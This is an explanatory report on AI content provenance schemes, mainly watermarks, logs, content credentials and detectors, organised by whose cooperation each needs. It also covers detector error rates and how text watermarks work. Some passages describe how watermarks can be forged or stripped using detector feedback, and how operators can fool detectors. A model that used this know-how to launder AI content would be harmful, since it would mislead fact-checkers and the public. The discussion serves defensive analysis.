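# AI Provenance Schemes Sorted by Whose Cooperation They Need

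## What is AI provenance, and which parties are involved?

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines the provenance of digital content as its source and the history of changes to it. AI provenance concerns content that a generative model (a system trained to produce text, images, sound or video) may have made. A provenance scheme is any method for establishing where such content came from. People want these schemes for many purposes. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) mentions dealing with spam, scams and faked pornography, checking student work and court evidence, and keeping machine-written text out of the data that trains the next model.

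A hoax in July 2026 involved all the main parties. On July 7, an account on X posted a picture of Mitch McConnell, a US senator from Kentucky, apparently on life support in a hospital. McConnell had been hospitalized and then out of public view for weeks, so the picture was believable, and it spread on X and Reddit. *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026) describes uploading it to a public page where OpenAI checks files for marks left by its own tools. The page detected SynthID, a hidden signal in the pixels that Google developed and OpenAI had begun adding to images only seven weeks earlier. The fact-checking site Snopes also confirmed that the picture was fake. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the signal had survived screenshots and reposting.

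The company that trains a model is its developer. It decides whether to build a mark into the model and who gets a copy of the model. The operator runs the model and produces content with it. An operator like OpenAI sees the request, the account that made it, the time and the finished file before releasing the picture, so it can add a mark or keep a copy. OpenAI was both developer and operator of the model behind the McConnell picture. The developer and operator together make up the generator.

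The user who asked for the picture knows where it came from but, in a hoax, has good reason not to say. The user can also crop it, edit it or photograph the screen before posting. X and Reddit are distributors, parties that carry content to an audience. A distributor sees the uploaded file and the account that uploaded it, and can scan, label or remove the file. It can also unintentionally destroy evidence of a file's origin. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format among the things that strip or break the information attached to a file.

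The last party is the verifier, anyone who wants to know where the content came from, such as a fact-checker, a teacher, a judge or a doubtful viewer. Verifiers usually have only the copy that reached them, so professionals look for the oldest one. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) relied partly on Google's watermark, which was still readable in the earliest versions of a faked photograph of the German chancellor with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

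### Three questions

A verifier may ask whether AI made the content, which model made it, or whether a real camera captured it. Each question needs different evidence.

"Did AI make this?" had a clear answer for the hospital picture, but often it doesn't. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentic media from a camera or microphone, fully synthetic media, and mixed media that AI has modified. They expect mixed media to become most of what circulates. For a mixed file, "yes" is nearly useless because it covers both a brightened holiday photo and a real crowd with an invented speaker added. The verifier needs to know what changed and where in the picture.

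Identifying which model made a piece of content is harder than detecting that AI made it. In *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its watermark, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) argue that the two tasks are materially different. Even a reliable detector of AI images typically wouldn't identify the system that made them. Their watermark therefore has room for a payload, a short hidden message that can distinguish one model from another. Knowing which model made an image matters to anyone who wants to hold a company responsible for a harmful picture, and to a company that wants to show its model did not produce one.

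Knowing which model made a file does not reveal who used the model. OpenAI's checking service can return the issuing company, the model and the time of creation if the file contains them, but its documentation, *Content provenance*, tells people not to infer an account or individual creator from the result.

The camera question came up about the same senator five days after the hoax, on July 12, when McConnell's office released a photograph of him beside his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Social media users promptly called it AI-generated or a leftover from 2023. PolitiFact's *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Google's tools found no mark in the photograph. Matthew Stamm, a forensics researcher at Drexel University, analysed the pixels, and a team under Hany Farid, who co-founded a company that detects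 manipulated media, examined the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI. PolitiFact rated the claims false, which seems right.

Still, all of this is evidence of absence, and some of it is weak. According to OpenAI, a file with no detectable mark may have lost its metadata, had its watermark degraded, or come from an older model or another company's. Stamm told PolitiFact that there is no ironclad way to establish when someone took a photo once it has circulated online. A record made when the photo is taken would be far better evidence, and some cameras now create one. Young and colleagues list models from Nikon, Leica and Canon, as well as Google's Pixel 10 phone. PYMNTS's *Tech's Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable* reports that on May 11 Canon started its own service for signing photographs. A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since,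 but it does not prove that the caption describes the scene accurately.

### Five kinds of scheme

- A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the content itself, which a matching detector can read. SynthID is one.
- Log lookup compares a piece of content with the operator's stored record of what its system produced.
- Content credentials are digitally signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, in the format of an open standard called C2PA. AI tools and cameras can both write them.
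- A platform classifier is a detector that a distributor runs on the content people upload to its service.
- Forensic detection means judging from the content alone, with no mark or record, whether AI made it. Stamm and Farid did this with the rehabilitation photo.

A distributor and a fact-checker may well run the same detection software, but the distributor sees every upload and can act on the result. Schemes can also be combined. OpenAI's images carry both credentials, which hold more detail, and a watermark, which lasts longer. The main practical difference between the five schemes is which party has to act before the scheme works.

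### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it produces. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and everyone else sends requests to those servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. After that, according to Srinivasan, the developer cannot see or control what the model generates.

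Releasing a model for others to run splits the generator into two parties, the developer and the operator. The developer is usually a known company or laboratory. The operator is whoever has a copy of the model, which might be a hosting firm with customers and records or an anonymous person with a good graphics card. The operator is also the first to hold each file. *OpenMarkX* (2025), which presents a platform for watermarking the output of released models, starts from the fact that an operator can leave out any separate watermarking step. Stored records have the same problem, and Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking, that nobody can apply them to open models.

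Models become even harder to identify when people retrain released versions on new data, compress them or merge them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats both "What model is this?" and how the model has changed since release as research questions. A verifier trying to identify the model that made a picture may be looking for a private variant that exists on one computer.

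If the McConnell hoaxer had used a downloaded model that adds no mark to its images, OpenAI's page would have detected nothing, as it did with the rehabilitation photo five days later. No company would have had an account record or a log. Payne would have had only the other evidence in the article, which was tubes that blend into the gown, waxy skin, warped machines in the background, and the absence of any news report that a senator was on life support. Zhao and colleagues observe that the obvious artifacts of early generators have largely disappeared, so visual clues are becoming scarcer.

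### Error rates, and why the share of AI content matters

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of AI content it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-made content it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs one chooses the threshold above which it flags content. Lowering the threshold catches more AI content but also wrongly flags more human-made content, so a true-positive rate is not very informative on its own. Gowal and colleagues describe the usual remedy of fixing a low false-positive rate and reporting the true-positive rate at that setting. For instance, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of AI content a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human-made content.

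Neither number is what a verifier wants. Both describe how the detector behaves when somebody already knows the source. The verifier has a flag and wants to know how likely it is that AI made the item. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI text, stresses that these two probabilities run in opposite directions, and that getting from one to the other takes a further quantity, the base rate: the share of AI content among the items under examination. If π is that share, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

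share of flags that are correct = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common AI-made items are. For example, a detector might flag 90% of AI-made items and 1% of human-made ones. If it checks 10,000 items and 10% are AI-made, it flags 900 of the 1,000 AI items and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are AI-made, it flags 90 of the 100 AI items and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so about 48% of its flags are correct.

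| AI-made share of 10,000 items | AI items flagged | Human items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 75 | 97% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The share of correct alerts falls much faster for weaker detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of combining image detectors, found that at a 1% base rate only about 13% of one combination's alerts would be correct. A rival method reached 57%, mostly because the combination's false-positive rate was more than nine times higher.

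Most of the table uses real base rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found AI imagery in roughly a quarter of TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, but only about 5% on Instagram.

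A single service can have different base rates for uploads and streams. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) cites figures from the music service Deezer, where AI tracks made up about 44% of daily uploads and under 3% of streams. Nearly 99% of the example detector's flags would be correct on Deezer's uploads, compared with fewer than 74% on a random sample of its streams.

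So it matters who chooses the items. A fact-checker who examines only pictures that already look wrong works at a much higher base rate than a platform that scans everything, so the fact-checker can put more trust in a flag from the same software. But a higher base rate also makes an unflagged item more likely to be AI-made. When half of the items are AI-made, about 9% of those the example detector leaves unflagged are AI-made.

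The calculation also assumes a fixed false-positive rate, but in practice the rate varies. Developers measure it on held-out test data, and *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) points out that the result is a poor guide to the rate on content unlike that data. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, performs worst on short documents, according to its maker. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are old now, but the problem persists. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google then updated the tool. If the example detector's false-positive rate on some kind of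 picture is 5% instead of 1%, its flags are right two times in three when 10% of the pictures are AI-made, and about 15% of the time when 1% are.

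## How can provenance schemes be sorted by whose cooperation they need?

Provenance schemes often fail because someone did not do their part. A scheme needs a party's cooperation if the verifier no longer gets a correct answer when that party alone stops cooperating. A party that stops cooperating carries on its ordinary business but does nothing specifically to support the scheme, so a social network still compresses uploads and an AI company still sells pictures. A wrong answer counts as a failure, and so does "no mark found" on an AI-made picture, because the verifier learns nothing from it.

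The test has to be applied twice, when someone makes the content and again when someone checks it, because a scheme can need the same party both times. In the McConnell case, OpenAI both put a watermark into the picture and ran the page where Payne checked it. Without the watermark, the page would have found nothing. If OpenAI had kept the detector to itself, Payne would have needed to find somebody else who could read the watermark. The watermark survived reposting and screenshots, so the scheme needed no help from X or Reddit.

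Most providers of language models keep their watermark detectors secret, according to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), so anyone checking a passage depends on each provider for access.

### The seven schemes

Two of the five kinds of scheme have to be split, because their versions need different parties.

The operator's software, which the operator can switch off, adds a sampling watermark as the model generates content. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which the software picks a randomized set of "green" tokens (words or pieces of words) before each new token and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from it. A detector that can work out which tokens were green then tests whether the text contains more of them than chance would explain.

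A developer builds a weight-embedded watermark into the model. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes one such method, Stable Signature. The developer trains an extractor, a program that reads hidden messages out of images, and then adjusts the weights of the part of the model that produces the final picture until every picture carries the same message. Anyone who runs the model as released adds the mark, whether or not they know about it.

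Content credentials split by whether an AI tool or a camera signs first.

In the table, "required" means the scheme fails without the party. "Helps" means the scheme still works without the party, but for fewer files or fewer verifiers. "Not needed" means the scheme works just as well without the party. Other signers are parties outside the generator that sign a file or vouch for signatures, such as camera makers, editing software and the bodies that issue signing certificates. The table assumes that the verifier does the checking, except with the platform classifier.

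| Scheme | Developer | Operator | Distributor | Verifier | Other signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling watermark | helps | required (making and checking) | helps | required | not needed |
| Weight-embedded watermark | required (making and checking) | not needed | helps | required | not needed |
| Log lookup | not needed | required (making and checking) | helps | required | not needed |
| Content credentials on AI output | helps | required (making) | required | required | required |
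| Content credentials from cameras | not needed | not needed | required | required | required |
| Platform classifier | not needed | not needed | required (checking) | not needed | not needed |
| Forensic detection | not needed | not needed | helps | required | not needed |

A developer helps with a sampling watermark by shipping the watermarking code with the model, which Fritz recommends for open models. The developer's help isn't essential, since an operator can watermark the output of a model that somebody else trained. For example, Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested their design on a model from Meta's OPT family. Distributors help with watermarks by scanning for them, and with forensic detection by passing on a sharp copy, because small or blurry files are hard to analyse.

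Sampling watermarks, log lookup and credentials on AI output all need the cooperation of whoever runs the model when the output is generated. A closed model is run by a company with a reputation to protect, but anyone with a copy can run an open-weight model. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) excludes watermarks from its scope because they need cooperation from whoever creates or hosts the model, which people who deploy a model maliciously often won't give. A watermark embedded in the weights needs the developer's cooperation instead, and the developer can add it before release.

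Camera credentials need nothing from the AI generator. They can support a claim that a photograph is real, but they cannot show that a picture came from AI.

### Hard cases

**Publicly readable watermarks.** If a company publishes its watermark detector, people can check for the watermark without its help, even if the company goes out of business. A public detection page, like those run by OpenAI and Google, works only while the company keeps it running.

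According to Milis and colleagues, the standard reason for not publishing a watermark detector is that attackers could use its feedback to remove or forge the watermark. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that most watermarks use the same key to add the mark and to detect it. Anyone with the detector therefore has the key and can put the company's mark on text its model never produced.

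Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, get around this with a digital signature, which the operator creates with a secret key and anyone can verify with a published one. Nobody can forge the signature without the secret key. To hide the signature in the text, the software generates a short stretch, checks whether it encodes the next piece of the signature, and tries again if it doesn't. Milis and colleagues object that the watermark is fragile, because detection needs an unbroken span of the text to survive and modest rewriting can defeat it. They also object that related designs are impractical for predictable text, where the model has few alternative wordings to choose from.

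Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that needs the company's cooperation only for disputes. For each token, their software picks one of two keys at random. The company publishes one key and keeps the other private. In untouched text the two keys give similar scores. A forger who works with the public key raises the public score without raising the private one to match, so a large gap between them is evidence of tampering. Only the company can compare the two scores. A teacher could check an essay without the company's help, but a person accused of writing a forged text would still need it.

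Reading a mark in a text is also not enough to blame a model for what the text says. Zhao and colleagues explain that a detector that tolerates small edits will also accept a genuine output that someone has edited to make it harmful. They therefore distinguish detection, which should tolerate edits, from attribution, which should reject any text that the model did not produce word for word. A company can publish the key for either one without publishing the other, so "publicly detectable" is ambiguous.

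Fritz describes platforms running detectors on uploads, news outlets using them on photographs that readers submit, and regulators using them to look for undisclosed deepfakes. The same program can be both a platform classifier and a forensic detector, but only the platform classifier needs the platform's continued cooperation. If X stopped scanning uploads, its readers would lose the labels, but a forensics researcher like Stamm could still analyse the pixels.

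Platforms can also label content without a classifier. Susser and colleagues report that Meta labels some content using its own and other companies' watermarks and metadata. If the other companies stop marking their output, Meta can't apply the labels that depend on their marks. The platform classifier row covers only labels that a platform can produce on its own.

Content credentials need cooperation from the most parties. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes the underlying record, called a manifest, which names the signer of each step. When an AI service signs a picture, the verifier needs a trusted list or certificate to know that the signature belongs to the service. If the user crops the picture, the editing program has to add its own signed entry. The platform then has to leave the metadata in place, and the viewer's software has to be able to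 read it. If any of these is missing, the picture looks much like one that was never signed or one that was tampered with. Taking a screenshot has the same effect.

These rows mark the distributor as "required" on the assumption that the file travels over the public internet, but a photographer who sends the original straight to a picture editor uses no platform. A chain can also begin partway along. Fritz mentions that a news organisation could sign a picture at publication, vouching for it from that point on, even if nobody signed it earlier. Credentials should therefore work best where one institution controls several links in the chain, and *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends starting with newsrooms, election offices, courts and similar bodies.

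An operator can also label an image with plain metadata by writing "AI-generated" into an ordinary field of the file. This requires cooperation from the operator and the distributor, but no one has to sign anything. Anyone can edit or delete the field, though, so a verifier who reads it is trusting everyone who has handled the file.

### Earlier classifications

Most surveys sort detection methods by technique or timing. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) follows a common practice and divides them into proactive methods, which insert a mark before release, and reactive methods, which examine the content afterwards. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) also considers how much of the model's inner workings the detector can use, which matters to someone building a detector. *In Transparency We Trust?*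 (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), written for the Mozilla Foundation, separates labels people can see from marks only machines can read. None of these divisions shows who could stop a scheme from working.

Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, comes closer, dividing detection methods into those that need cooperation from the builders of AI systems and those that don't. Watermarking is in the first group, and classifiers and statistical tests are in the second. Tewari explains the consequences by treating detection as a choice between two hypotheses about an item X:

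H₀: X came from P_natural, the distribution of content that AI did not make
H₁: X came from P_AI, the distribution of AI-made content

A detector without a watermark relies on the difference between P_AI and P_natural. Nothing prevents developers from bringing the two arbitrarily close, and the detector gets less reliable as they do. A watermark adds a difference to the generator's output that better models don't erase. So Tewari finds cooperative methods more reliable under the right conditions, but non-cooperative methods more adaptable.

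That explanation is sound, but two groups are too few. "Builders" covers both developers and operators. The distinction doesn't matter for ChatGPT, because OpenAI is both. For a downloaded model, though, a sampling watermark depends on the person running it, while a weight-embedded one depends on the laboratory that trained it. Camera credentials don't fit either. They would be grouped with classifiers because they need nothing from AI builders, but they depend on a camera maker, a certificate issuer and every platform the file passes through. The division also leaves out the second moment, so it treats a watermark with a secret detector the same as one with a public detector.

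The Commission's study is the fullest earlier account. Fritz sorts methods for images and video into content credentials, plain metadata, watermarks and passive detection, and discusses what different parties should do to support them. For credentials, AI providers should sign their output, platforms should preserve and check the metadata, users need tools that display it, and regulators might endorse lists of trusted signers. This division of labour is useful, but it doesn't separate the jobs a scheme needs from those that only improve it. A verifier can still read a credential if a regulator never samples content for compliance, but not if a platform deletes the metadata. The four categories also leave out log lookup, even though a company that keeps records could identify its output without marking it.

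Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences*, a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, likewise names key actors for each type of measure. It covers a wider range of measures, including filters that stop a model from producing harmful content and rules against sharing it. For detection, it lists only online platforms as key actors, omitting fact-checkers and teachers. *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) looks more closely at watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels and context notes, and assesses what deploying each would take.

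### Objections to the test

"Required" covers different degrees of cooperation, from a company that gives its detector to everybody to one that gives it to a few platforms. Fritz considers an arrangement in which companies share detection with platforms, and with law enforcement on request, but not with the public. A social network could then check for the watermark but a teacher could not, so the table has to be read for one verifier at a time.

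The risk of forgery also depends on how much detail a detector reveals. In one test by Milis and colleagues, an attacker changed about 10% of the words in a human-written text to make it look watermarked. This worked 0.2% of the time with no detector, 0.3% with a detector that answered only yes or no, and 56.3% with one that showed a score for every token. A detector that shows only an overall score is nearly as risky as one that scores every token, because an attacker can estimate each token's contribution from how the total changes. A company could therefore release a yes-or-no detector with little extra risk of this kind of forgery, which weakens the case for keeping detectors entirely secret. However, a yes-or-no detector does help someone remove a watermark, because they can keep editing until the answer is no.

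Schemes also differ in how many participants they need. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) considers having social media companies send suspicious posts to AI companies, which would check whether their models had produced them. The scheme would need many bilateral partnerships. If each of ten AI companies made a separate agreement with each of ten platforms, there would be a hundred agreements. A single partnership would still identify some posts, so if one company withdrew, the scheme would cover less but could continue.

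The operator can be more than one company. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), a study of AI image generators, describes apps that send their users' requests to another company's model. The company running the model can mark the image before returning it, and the app can add a mark afterwards. Either mark is enough to complete the operator's part in making the content. Who the operator is becomes less clear on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where the site provides the interface for generating images but the model's owner controls the settings.

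The test shows what happens when a party does nothing, but a party can also work against a scheme. An operator who runs a model with a weight-embedded watermark produces marked images without doing anything extra, but a hostile operator can try to remove the mark from the weights or the finished image. Forensic detection needs nothing from the operator, but according to Fritz, an operator can often fool a detector by making changes to an image that are too small for people to notice. Signers can also sign false statements, and the C2PA standard does not require anyone to check them.

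"Not needed" therefore means only that a party cannot break the scheme by neglecting it. This is still useful to know, because many failures come from neglect. Social networks commonly strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy, not to hide where a picture came from, and they could be persuaded to stop. Parler and Gab, however, are unlikely to work with AI companies at all, according to the study of influence operations. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that most people will probably never try to remove a watermark, so even a fragile one can be useful, for example for keeping AI images out of training data. The test is more accurate for these ordinary cases than for a determined hoaxer.

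**The user is also a party.** The table has no column for the person who asks a closed model for a picture. Under the test, almost every entry in that column would be "not needed", because companies design watermarks, logs and classifiers to work without the user's help. Susser and colleagues describe watermarking as a collaboration between the AI provider and whoever runs the detector, which has to withstand users and distributors who may want to remove the mark. A user who works against a scheme matters far more than one who just doesn't help. Credentials can be lost even without hostility, since someone who shares a screenshot instead of the original file drops the record by accident. For a downloaded model, the operator column already covers the user.

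Another scheme, asking people to disclose that they used AI, depends almost wholly on users. Fritz suggests that phones or editing apps could detect a likely AI image and offer to add a disclosure before the user shares it. Someone planning a hoax would decline, but many people making pictures for fun might accept.

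## What does a watermark need from the company that runs the model?

A sampling watermark depends heavily on the operator because of how a language model writes. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a set of answers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey" but almost certainly won't be "sugary". Readers rarely care which of the two likely words comes up, and the software uses a random number to choose.

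A sampling watermark interferes with that draw. The draw happens on the operator's computers, so nobody else can add this kind of mark.

### Green lists

In the green-list design of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the possible next tokens into green and red. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The software then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token. This multiplies each green token's probability by e^δ before the software rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

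Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, only "overcast" is green, and δ is 1. The probability of "overcast" rises to about 73%. In another of Anthropic's examples, "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", suppose the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Mathematica" is red and every alternative is green, the alternatives together rise only from 0.1% to about 0.3%. The amount of choice at a step is called its entropy. A watermark needs entropy, so it is weak in code and in short factual answers.

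The detector doesn't need the model, only the text and the key. It recreates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. Human writers know nothing about the lists, so if half the vocabulary is green, about half of their tokens will be green by accident. The z-score measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce.

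If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A count of 130 gives a z-score of 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

If somebody replaces half of the passage with their own writing, the 100 surviving tokens still contain about 65 green ones, and the 100 new tokens contain about 50. The expected total is 115, and z falls to about 2.1. About one in 60 unmarked passages scores that high. A detector set to 1% false positives requires a z of about 2.3, so on average the half-replaced passage falls just short.

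A longer passage can make up for dilution, but it has to be much longer, because the z-score is proportional to the share of marked text and grows only with the square root of the length. With the same half-and-half mixture, the passage would need 800 tokens to get back to 4.2.

The formula also treats tokens as independent, but real text repeats phrases. If a passage used one phrase ten times, the formula would count the same green tokens ten times. In its tests of this design, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* therefore counts each distinct pair of context and token only once.

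### Changing only the randomness

Green lists slightly change the distribution that the text is drawn from. Researchers usually measure this distortion as a rise in perplexity, which is how badly another language model predicts the text. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) calls such schemes distortion-based. Distortion-free schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged and use the key only as the source of randomness for sampling.

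The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed an early version of a text watermark in 2022. A secret key and the preceding tokens generate a number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the token with the highest value of u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Over many keys, the software picks each token with exactly probability p. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of u, and someone with the key can detect this by recomputing those values. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of a die. The game plays the same, but a spectator who knows pi can tell afterwards where the rolls came from.

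A remaining side effect is that repeated answers to one prompt come out more alike than they otherwise would, because the same key and the same preceding words always give the same numbers.

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for text, uses a method called tournament sampling. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, and a likely token can be drawn more than once. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a "g-value" for each candidate. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher g-value from each pair, repeating this until one is left, which becomes the next token. Using more rounds makes the watermark stronger.

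A single match shows why this works. Suppose every g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and "overcast" and "grey" are again equally likely. Half the time both draws produce the same word, and the match changes nothing. When the draws differ, the winner has a g-value of 1 three times in four. The winner's g-value therefore averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Neither word gains in the long run, since each is equally likely to have the higher g-value. In the "Mathematica" case, nearly all draws are identical, so the average barely moves from 0.5. The detector recomputes the g-values for a whole passage and takes their mean.

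That is the non-distortionary setting. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary one, which gives a stronger signal and behaves more like a green list.

OpenAI's textGrain falls between the two families. According to OpenAI, the software prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities, each favouring different tokens, and balances them so that their average matches the model's original probabilities. The key selects a set, and the software makes a fresh random draw from it. OpenAI says it did not use SynthID for text because textGrain keeps more variety between answers to the same prompt.

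The variety makes the mark harder to detect in edited text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse long texts that people have edited. They suppose that a share n^(−p) of a text's n tokens still carries the mark, and that the model's uncertainty at each step is n^(−q). A detector can find textGrain only if p + q is below 1/2, whereas Aaronson's method works as long as 2p + q is below 1. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely token has a 90% probability at every step, and ignoring constant factors, textGrain needs about 10% of the tokens to keep the mark and Aaronson's method about 3%. They attribute the difference to textGrain's small, fixed number of adjusted sets. Using more sets would make the mark easier to find, but only with a better detector than the one OpenAI has described.

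### Pictures, sound and video

A picture has much more room for a watermark than a paragraph does, because software can slightly change millions of pixel values without anyone noticing. Designers can add the watermark while the model is generating the picture or afterward.

VideoSeal adds a watermark to finished images and videos. It uses two programs trained together, an embedder that hides a short message in the file and an extractor that reads it back. The check resembles counting green tokens. If the message has 100 bits, an unmarked picture should match about 50 of them by chance, and a picture that matches 80 almost certainly carries the mark. VideoSeal works with any generator because it doesn't need access to the model. But the embedder can mark ordinary photos too, so the mark alone doesn't prove that a picture is AI-generated.

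Tree-Ring and Stable Signature both add a watermark during generation. Stable Signature does this through the model's weights. Tree-Ring uses the fact that most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it to produce a picture. It hides a pattern in the starting noise. To check a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and looks for the pattern, so it needs the key and a copy of the model or something close to it.

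Audio watermarks work much the same way, using a signal that listeners can't hear. OpenAI recommends checking clips of 10 to 60 seconds. It warns that heavy cropping or compression can make the watermark in a file undetectable, although ordinary screenshots of an image often leave it readable.

### Who marks what

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that the researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no difference. The test was large, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that it used the non-distortionary setting, which by design should not make a single response worse. Google ran the comparison itself and published only totals.

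Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text, applied by default worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to one region. The change was prompted by the EU's AI Act, and *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Anthropic as one of the first large developers to explain how it would comply in practice. At first, only models launched from August 2 onwards were to carry the mark. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026), and Anthropic has since extended the mark to older models, including Opus 3.

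Watermarking can involve cloud providers and customers as well as the company that runs the model. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models carry the text mark when customers reach them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, but on six of the older models the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain sampling settings from their defaults. OpenAI says coverage of its models on Microsoft's Azure varies and tells customers to ask Microsoft.

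OpenAI built a text watermark years ago and explained in 2024 why it was holding it back. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 5, 2026) still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company now marks ChatGPT text in the EU and lets API customers, who build on its models, turn the mark on anywhere. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) adds that the EU marking includes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

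Much of the industry is converging on SynthID for pictures and sound. Google (2026) named Nvidia as an earlier adopter and announced at its May conference that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs would join. By July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also listed Apple as a partner. OpenAI added SynthID to its audio at the end of that month.

### Does the mark make the output worse?

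Anthropic's announcement caused an uproar. Users variously said that the watermark would damage text, especially code, that it would secretly identify them, that it was easy to remove, and that it was impossible to escape. Some cancelled their subscriptions. A GitHub tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than ten thousand stars in a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

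Anthropic answered that the mark has no practical effect on quality and adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Outsiders can check the claim about characters and tokens on Claude itself, and it has held up so far, but they can't check the claim about quality because they can't get the same model's output with the mark switched off.

Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the published method on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in the non-distortionary setting. They had each model answer 500 open-ended prompts three times: once with the mark, once without it from the same random seed, and once without it from a different seed. The third answer shows how much two ordinary runs differ. They did the same with 364 programming problems, at ten samples per problem. Before starting, they set the largest acceptable difference at 5% in perplexity and five percentage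 points in the share of programs that pass their tests. For prose, a language model also compared the answers in pairs without being told which was marked, and they wanted the marked answers' win rate to be between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity of prose with the mark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Win rate of marked prose | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Programs passing, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
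| Programs passing, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose caught at 200 tokens, 1% false positives | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught at 400 tokens, 1% false positives | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

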